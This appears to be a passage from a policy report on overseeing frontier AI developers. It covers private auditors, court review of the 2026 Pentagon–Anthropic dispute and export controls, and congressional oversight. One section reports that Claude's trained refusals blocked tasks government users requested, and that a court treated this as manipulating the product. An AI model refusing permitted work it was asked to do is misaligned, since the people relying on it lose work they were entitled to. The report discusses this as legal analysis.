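Inspected firms can also cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and supervises the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI developer or its auditor would have at least as much reason to find out which tests an inspector planned to repeat.

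The Supreme Court reduced the board's independence in 2010. Until then, only the SEC could dismiss board members, and only for serious faults. The Court assumed that the president, in turn, could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. A small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticised challenged this arrangement, together with a campaign group. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the Court held by five votes to four that the two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck out the board members' protection and let the board continue.

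The SEC has since replaced the whole board once, dismissed a chair in 2021 and reportedly pressed another to resign in 2025. After *Slaughter*, the remaining layer of protection against removal has very probably gone too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

### The Accord tested against this record

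The Accord resembles Gujarat's old system in the ways that mattered most. The company picks and pays the auditor, and nobody repeats the measurements. The Accord is weaker in one way, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors, while Gujarat's reported to a regulator that could close a factory.

That committee is the Accord's best feature, and it resembles the post-Enron rule that put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. The signatories are also few and famous, so a false audit would be more embarrassing for OpenAI than for a dye factory in Ahmedabad. But Arthur Andersen was famous too, and that did not prevent its audit failures at Enron.

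The six companies could fix much of this without a new law. Suppose each paid $10 million a year into a common fund that assigned auditors at random. The fund would receive $60 million a year, four times CAISI's appropriation. Giving CAISI a fifth of that to repeat a random sample of the tests would nearly double its budget. CAISI's head would still answer to the commerce secretary, so the auditors should send their findings to CAISI and the board committee at the same time, making it harder for either to suppress them.

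Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for smoke. Many engineers can measure soot, but few groups can test whether a model helps with a nerve agent, and some of them already work for one of the AI companies. If only three groups were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, there would be only one left to assign. Repeating a test is also difficult, because the company may have updated the model since and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Companies would have to keep a copy of each version they submit, and testers would have to run each test many times.

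### Why use private assessors at all?

Given that record, a government might prefer to do all the testing itself. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told KIOS that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. But there are three good arguments for private assessors.

Private auditors can start sooner, because a developer can sign a contract with an existing evaluation group in weeks, without the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI bill. They can pay staff more than the federal salary scale allows, because they can charge developers enough to match the developers' own salaries. One group can serve California, Washington and Brussels, so each government does not have to build its own. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers,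 told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). That makes scarce evaluation expertise more valuable as models become more powerful.

After *Slaughter*, the strongest reason to use private auditors is their distance from the government. The president can have the head of CAISI dismissed for an unwelcome result, but he cannot dismiss a chemist at a private laboratory. Companies may also share more with an assessor that has no use for their models as weapons.

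But licensing gives the government some of that power back. If the Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's licence, an official who dislikes its report on a friendly company can threaten the verifier's whole business without dismissing anyone. The law could require written reasons and a court hearing before a licence is revoked. A verifier licensed by both California and the federal government would also have some protection, because it could keep part of its work if one of them revoked its licence.

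## Review by the courts

A court hearing would protect a verifier or an AI company only as far as the law lets the judge examine the official decision and order a remedy. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. The general American rules are in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", exceed an agency's powers or skip required procedures.

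### What a reviewing court can do

If an AI overseer orders a company to stop selling a chemistry model, the company can sue because the order harms it directly, and a customer who loses the product often can too. But if the overseer leaves a dangerous model on sale, someone who fears it will be used in a poisoning can rarely sue. American courts require a concrete injury, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Courts are therefore much better at stopping an overseer from overreaching than at making it act.

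Courts also usually wait for a final decision before they review an agency's conduct. They may therefore never review an official who hints at trouble over the telephone or leaves a model at the back of a testing queue, because that official may never make a final decision.

A judge normally considers only the documents the agency had when it decided and the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend a decision with a better reason they thought of later. Written reasons are therefore valuable even when nobody outside the agency reads them at first.

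Judges defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact. If the overseer's chemists and the company's chemists disagree and both did competent work, the overseer wins. The overseer may lose if it tested the wrong version or ignored the company's results. Judges have owed agencies less deference on questions of law since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means. They defer more on both facts and law when an agency invokes national security.

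A court that finds a decision unlawful can set it aside and forbid officials to repeat it. It can also send the decision back for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did this in August 2026 with the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a military company. The Pentagon had not given Hesai a proper chance to reply. The APA does not provide damages, so a company that wins cannot use it to recover lost sales.

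### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 two courts reviewed much the same decision and reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

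In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. As a customer, the department could reasonably refuse to let a supplier restrict lawful operations, but it could have bought from another supplier.

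On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were in tension, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation an hour later and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

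The official justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received notice the next day but did not receive one of the formal determinations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

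| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct counts? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is the risk? | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or acts that otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction, or acts that otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court? | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim decision | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
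| Final decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government's lawyers stopped pressing the point. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do this, that the department tests each new model before using it, and that nobody had given a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic.

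She also found procedural faults that a judge can identify without knowledge of AI. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran the negotiations, wrote it instead. The statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees mentioned none.

Officials' conduct suggested that the stated reason was not the real one. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

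The judge set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the department remained free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, as well as its claims against several agencies that had taken only interim steps.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that national security cannot end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. His group, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration.

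### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The National Law Review explains their main holding: Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this counted as manipulating the product under section 4713. The majority took "manipulate" in the dictionary sense of skilfully controlling something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It therefore asked what Anthropic did and not why. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.)

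The judges also had practical reasons. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected. An officer who relies on a model during an attack has good reason to worry about such a failure, whatever the company's motives.

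Those incidents were weaker evidence than they sound. The refusals that Lin examined happened while the CDC was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the operation abroad.

Katsas accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would do, because checking Claude's uses system by system would be slow and uncertain. He thought a hearing after the exclusion was enough, given the need to act quickly. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. On free speech, he found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

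Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that "or otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, that reading might also make a software company a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying.

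The majority makes a fair textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one has "adversary". But Henderson's reading gives the word "maliciously" a distinct meaning. If any deliberate change to a product's function counted as manipulation, Congress would hardly have needed to mention malicious changes.

### Why similar facts gave opposite results

The different wording explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under section 3252. The wording does not explain the free speech rulings, because both courts applied the same Constitution.

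This is partly because the two courts were reviewing different actions. Lin was also considering the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing private business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. Those measures went well beyond protecting military computers and looked more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

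The two courts also drew different inferences from the department's decision to keep negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism. Katsas concluded that the criticism had not bothered the department, while Lin concluded that nobody really thought Anthropic was a saboteur. Both could be right if officials were angry about the contract and exaggerated the danger to gain leverage.

Finally, the courts differed in how much they deferred to the department. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit gave the department more latitude because the department was assessing national security. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If opacity is enough to justify suspicion, the department could exclude almost any AI company, because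 all frontier models are opaque.

Party loyalty is only a partial explanation. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who dissented.

For now, Anthropic has won in one court, but the other court's ruling keeps it excluded from defence work. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive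 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

### The fastest power has the weakest check

Both courts could ask whether the Pentagon had acted reasonably. They could hardly have done so for the export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the government's export-control functions from the APA's rules on public rule-making and judicial review. The main exception covers penalties.

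A company could therefore ignore such a letter and contest the penalty, but a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. It could also argue that the order violates the Constitution, or that officials plainly exceeded the statute. The second argument seldom works. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that the Commerce Department violated a clear statutory command. An order that rests on a merely doubtful reading of the law, roughly the fault critics found in the June letter, would probably survive that test.

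| Power used against Anthropic in 2026 | How soon it took effect | What a court can ordinarily ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designation under section 3252 | At once | Was it lawful, reasonable and properly made? |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | At once | The same, with the case going straight to an appeals court |
| Export-control letter | The same evening | Was it unconstitutional, or plainly beyond the statute? |

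The exemption makes some sense for physical goods. A machine tool is hard to recover once it has left the country, and the reasons for stopping it may rest on secret intelligence. The exemption makes less sense for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can restrict access while a judge considers the case. If the bill to extend export controls to remote use becomes law without a review clause, officials could cut off access to a model under firmer legal authority and still face very little review. Congress could avoid this by allowing ordinary court review of any export order that also shuts off American users.

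### Courts and the state's own algorithms

Courts have also reviewed governments' own use of algorithms. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link data such as benefits, tax, debt and housing records and flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials ran it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents when it flagged them. Dutch law allows organisations to sue on behalf of others, and civil liberties groups and a trade union did so.

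On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, partly to stop people from gaming it. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but said that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI. Parliament later passed a law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and private firms pool data to fight fraud and organised crime.

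In Britain, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that had scanned his face in Cardiff. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020. The judges found that police officers had too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. They also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The court did not find the scanning itself disproportionate.

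The force rewrote its policy and resumed scanning. In 2022 the national police college published guidance on the cameras, and in 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software. It found no statistically significant racial bias at the settings it recommended, though lower settings produced more false matches for Black people. By 2024 British police were scanning millions of faces a year. Bridges's case led to better rules and a proper test, but it did not reduce surveillance.

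Neither court had to understand the software in detail, because in both cases the government could not show that anyone independent had checked it. An agency that oversees AI could lose a case for the same reason if it uses AI to choose which companies to inspect.

### Objections to relying on judges

The most common objection to review by the courts is that judges lack technical knowledge. This is a serious problem when two laboratories disagree about a nerve agent, but it matters less than it seems when the fault is a missing document or a decision by the wrong official, as in much of Lin's ruling. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal seats economists beside lawyers, and an AI tribunal could do the same with engineers, though it would need strict conflict-of-interest rules for those with ties to AI companies.

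American judges can also appoint their own experts. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants named four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused disease throughout the body. The panel gave the courts good neutral advice, but an AI model would be obsolete before such a panel reported.

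Judges also tend to defer when the evidence is secret. British courts can hold closed hearings in which a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues for the excluded party. The advocate usually cannot discuss the secret evidence with that party, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about how a model works. Letting some of the company's own cleared staff see the evidence would be better. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon designated it. In the California case, the government filed its whole record publicly, so secrecy was not the obstacle.

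Delay is the hardest problem. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won temporary protection in California in 17 days. The other court refused to suspend the exclusion and put the case on a fast schedule, but still took 200 days to decide it, according to dates from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That was longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had originally given its offices to remove Claude. If an unlawful order costs a company $2 million a day, the company loses $400 million over a 200-day case, which it probably cannot recover, compared with $28 million over a 14-day case.

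Courts can move faster in urgent cases. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled on the law forcing TikTok's sale one week after hearing the case. A statute could require courts to rule on any halt order within two weeks. To meet that deadline, the judge could first decide whether the order has written reasons and a legal basis, and leave disputes over test results for a longer hearing.

Companies can also use courts to wear a regulator down. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in 1990 that court defeats pushed the American car safety agency away from writing new standards and towards ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. However, in a study of the Interior Department's rules, Jason and Susan Yackee found little sign that legal procedures had generally slowed rule-making.

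A European case shows how to keep a lawsuit from delaying a remedy. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google fought the decision until it finally lost in 2024, but it had to change its conduct within months of the fine. An AI law could likewise keep a halt order in force during a court case unless the company shows that it will probably win. This rule would be hardest on small developers. A start-up whose only product is offline may go bankrupt before the judgment, so a quick first hearing would help it more than a right of appeal.

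## Legislatures and the opposition

Unlike a court, a legislature can press an overseer to act and can ask whether its policy is wise. It can question officials both about leaving a dangerous model on sale and about withdrawing a safe one, and it can change the law if it dislikes the answers.

### What a legislature can do to an overseer

Legislators have the most influence before an overseer exists, when they write its mandate. A mandate that covered only hacking, as the NSA's benchmark does, would leave out nerve agents, while one that covered "unsafe AI" in general would let officials decide what counts as unsafe.

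Legislators can also influence who runs the body. The commerce secretary can choose the head of CAISI without Senate approval, but the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary, a post that normally requires Senate confirmation. Senators can use the confirmation hearing to extract commitments, such as a promise to publish the reasons for halt orders. A president can delay confirmation for a while by naming an acting official.

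Congress also sets the overseer's budget, but this control works only if the executive spends the money as instructed. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat likely to chair the House science committee, accuses agencies of withholding funds that Congress told them to spend. She wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive". For CAISI, that could mean naming a sum for testing and a deadline for the department to spend it.

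Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chairs of the House oversight and judiciary committees can issue subpoenas on their own but must first consult the senior minority member. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* describes this requirement as almost meaningless.

Subpoenas work poorly against the executive. If an official ignores one, the House can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. The House can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after the president he had served left office. The next majority may meet similar resistance. On 9 November White House counsel William Scharf warned Representative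 Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the oversight committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

A committee investigating an AI overseer can also seek documents from companies, which keep copies of what officials send them. In June 2026, a committee could have subpoenaed the export-control letter from Anthropic instead of from the Commerce Department. A company that had received a favour from the overseer would be less cooperative, and the Justice Department might not prosecute it for refusing to comply.

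If the law requires the overseer to report to Congress, a committee does not have to know what to ask for. Courts can also use these reports, even if no legislator reads them. Judge Lin, for example, relied partly on the gaps in Hegseth's letters to Congress when she ruled for Anthropic.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power. In 2013 the public learned that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a law due to expire in June 2015. Its supporters needed votes to renew it, and Congress ended the bulk collection as part of the bargain. But useful powers can expire too. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that inspected security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. It would be safer to put expiry dates on an AI overseer's emergency and secret powers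 than on its authority to test.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot read every decision an agency makes. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways they can still oversee it. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for faults. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups ways to find faults themselves, such as access to documents and a right to a hearing, and responds when they complain.

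McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, which relies on routine inspection. Much of the effort in routine inspection goes to decisions that nobody objects to, while a legislator who responds to a complaint earns a voter's gratitude. A committee that holds few routine inspections may therefore not be neglecting its work.

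The argument depends on people knowing when they are at risk. A company hit by a halt order will complain to Congress. But if the overseer quietly clears a dangerous model, the people it endangers do not know, and the company that benefits will not tell them. Like lawsuits, fire alarms therefore catch overreach more reliably than leniency.

A few patrols could cover that gap. Suppose an overseer clears 50 models a year and committee staff examine five clearances chosen at random. The staff would have a 10% chance of examining any one corrupt clearance, but a 69% chance of examining at least one if an official had corruptly cleared ten of the 50 models. Examining five files a year is not much work, although the staff would have to be able to recognise a bad clearance.

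Complaints can also mislead. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) addresses the dispute over whether oversight lets legislators make up for bureaucrats' greater expertise. That depends largely on whether legislators have a reason to believe their informant, such as a penalty for lying. An AI company's complaint that the overseer went easy on a rival is therefore more credible if the company makes it under oath.

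### Party rivalry as the working check

Madison expected members of Congress to resist the president out of ambition for their own institution. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that American politics stopped working this way almost as soon as parties formed. A politician's career depends much more on the party's success than on the power of the House or Senate. When one party controls the presidency and both chambers, its legislators have little reason to check the president, whereas under divided control the other party has every reason to.

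The best evidence for their view comes from the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, who identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. Congress held nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings in that period, or about 100 a year, according to a summary on the politics site Good Authority. Majorities were consistently more willing to investigate when the other party held the White House, and when the parties were intensely polarised, they investigated only then.

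Parker and Dull counted congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004 and measured their length in days and the number of pages published. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) reports that divided government brought more and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

Other research suggests that party rivalry only partly explains congressional oversight. David Mayhew found in 1991 that high-profile investigations were about as common under one-party control as under divided control from 1946 to 1990. The parties were less cohesive then, so his result is compatible with Kriner and Schickler's. According to Brookings' *Investigations done right and wrong*, Paul Light examined 100 major investigations from 1945 to 2012 and concluded that divided government neither prevents good ones nor causes most of the bad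 ones. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) argue that committees also have policy reasons to watch agencies under unified government. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than earlier studies assumed, so counts of formal investigations probably understate its work under one-party control.

The evidence from the 737 MAX inquiries is also mixed. House Democrats investigated the FAA under a Republican president, but so did the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee. Party rivalry probably matters most when an investigation would embarrass the president personally, and less when it concerns a technical failure. An AI overseer could face either kind of investigation.

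### The midterms of November 2026

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau et al.). They take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries lawmakers have promised. Many concern the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation". Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

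Levinson and Pildes would predict all this, but the outgoing Republican majority has not simply protected the president. Its hardest case was Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most frontier models. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Senator John Curtis, also a Republican, asked which officials had spoken to the board.

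Other decisions were more partisan. The Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee kept the committee's members out of an interview with Huang, and Democrats said they had no part in that decision (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*). Lutnick was due to testify at a Senate hearing on 3 December but came off the witness list. This evidence suggests that the president's party will question companies and even policies, but is slower to make his officials answer in public.

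One party has held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for about 12 of the 26 years since the start of 2001. Every president who has taken office since 2009 began with their party in control of both chambers, so Congress is likely to be least vigilant when a new president is choosing who runs the AI overseer.

Divided government also makes it harder to pass the laws an overseer needs. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least 31 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. Investigations don't need the president's signature, so the next two years will probably produce more investigations than new laws.

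### Letting a minority investigate

Some countries give the opposition a right to investigate even when it lacks a majority. Article 44 of Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A quarter of the committee's members can then insist on particular witnesses and documents, and go to court if the majority refuses.

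The opposition's right to demand an inquiry proved useful against a weak regulator in 2020, when the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing. The year before, the financial regulator BaFin had banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported suspected fraud there. Three opposition parties with 216 of the 709 seats in parliament demanded an inquiry. The head of BaFin lost his job during the inquiry, and parliament later gave the agency stronger powers over company accounts. The scandal might have led to both without an inquiry, but the governing parties, with 399 seats, could not stop the opposition from having the regulator's conduct investigated.

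It is hard to decide how many members should be able to demand an inquiry. From 2013 to 2017 the opposition held only 20% of the seats, so the Bundestag temporarily let 120 members demand one. After the 2025 election, 158 members were needed. The Greens and the Left together had 149 seats and the far-right AfD had 152, so neither side could start an inquiry without votes from the other or from the government parties. A threshold low enough for the Greens and the Left would also have let the AfD, which many Germans consider a threat to democracy, demand inquiries on its own.

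In Britain, the House of Commons requires the chair of its Public Accounts Committee to come from the official opposition. Government MPs normally hold most of the other seats, so the chair can direct the questioning but cannot outvote them. The committee gets its evidence from the National Audit Office, and ministers cannot dismiss the head of that office. The committee asks whether departments spent money well and leaves the merits of policy to others, which helps members of rival parties agree. It could ask whether the AI Security Institute had bought useful tests, but it would have a weaker basis for asking whether ministers should have kept a particular model off the market.

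A 1928 American statute requires federal agencies to give information, on request, to any seven members of the House oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. In 2017 House Democrats, then in the minority, used it to request records about Trump's hotel in Washington, and the General Services Administration refused. An appeals court allowed them to sue, but they dropped the case after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court vacated the earlier ruling. It is still unsettled whether courts would enforce the statute.

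| Right | Who can use it | What they gain | What the majority keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German inquiry committee | A quarter of the Bundestag | Witnesses and documents, with recourse to a court | Most seats on the committee, and the main report |
| UK Public Accounts Committee | A chair from the opposition | Control of the questioning, with professional auditors | Most votes on the committee |
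| US 1928 statute | Seven House or five Senate committee members | Information from agencies, if courts enforce it | All subpoenas and hearings |

An AI statute could improve on the 1928 law by letting a quarter of the members of any committee that supervises the overseer ask about a specific halt order or clearance. The overseer would have 14 days to hand over its written reasons and test results, with secret parts available in a secure reading room. The statute should also say that the members can sue if the overseer refuses, although judges might still doubt that the Constitution allows such suits.

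The right belongs in the statute because each chamber writes its own rules, and a new majority can delete a minority's rights from them on its first day. Repealing a statute takes both chambers and usually the president. A limit on requests would prevent harassment. If each party could make ten requests a year, and each request took one tester two weeks to answer, they would use less than 2% of the time of the 50 testers imagined earlier.

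A minority could expose a bad order in this way but could not cancel it, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law. The Government Accountability Office offers an easier route, since it already accepts requests from the senior minority member of a committee, but it would need a clear legal right to see the overseer's test records.

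### The Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators can make little use of test results they cannot understand. Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Its reports compared options without recommending one. In 1983 the OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for this purpose.

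The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $20 million a year. They wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending, and critics thought the office's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis introduced a bipartisan bill to revive the office, citing AI. According to an article in Asterisk, revival is one of the more politically plausible ways to build expertise outside the executive, because it would strengthen Congress as a whole and not one party.

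The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, which does some of the OTA's old work. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mostly writes briefings of a few pages. Since 1990 the Bundestag has paid outside researchers, now at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to assess technology for it. Short briefings would suit AI better than the OTA's long studies, since a report that took two years would describe models that companies had already replaced. But an office that only reads other people's test results cannot tell whether the tests were sound. Ten testers of its own, at the $300,000 each assumed earlier, would cost Congress $3 million a year.

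For now, legislators are relying on ad hoc arrangements. House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to develop expertise with the "innovation community" (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, 2025). A new cross-party AI caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Those contacts will know a lot, but many will work for the company or agency at fault.

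### Theatre, territory and delay

Many congressional hearings are mostly for show, but they can still lower a president's approval. House members usually get five minutes each, which a practised witness can fill with one long answer. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler, 2014) compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006 with opinion polls, and found that an extra 20 days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval by about 2.5 points. A survey experiment also suggested that hearings reduce approval. Lower approval does not prove better conduct, since an official might respond to the pressure by hiding more. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* offers more direct evidence that oversight significantly changes what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

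The most productive part of an investigation usually comes before the public hearings. The House inquiry into the 737 MAX collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed some two dozen people. Private work becomes a problem when the public never sees the result. In 2023 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI that included technology executives. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame this secrecy in part for the failure of later AI bills, while Schumer blamed Republicans. Nobody can test either explanation, but interviewing people in private and then publishing the transcripts would avoid most of the problem.

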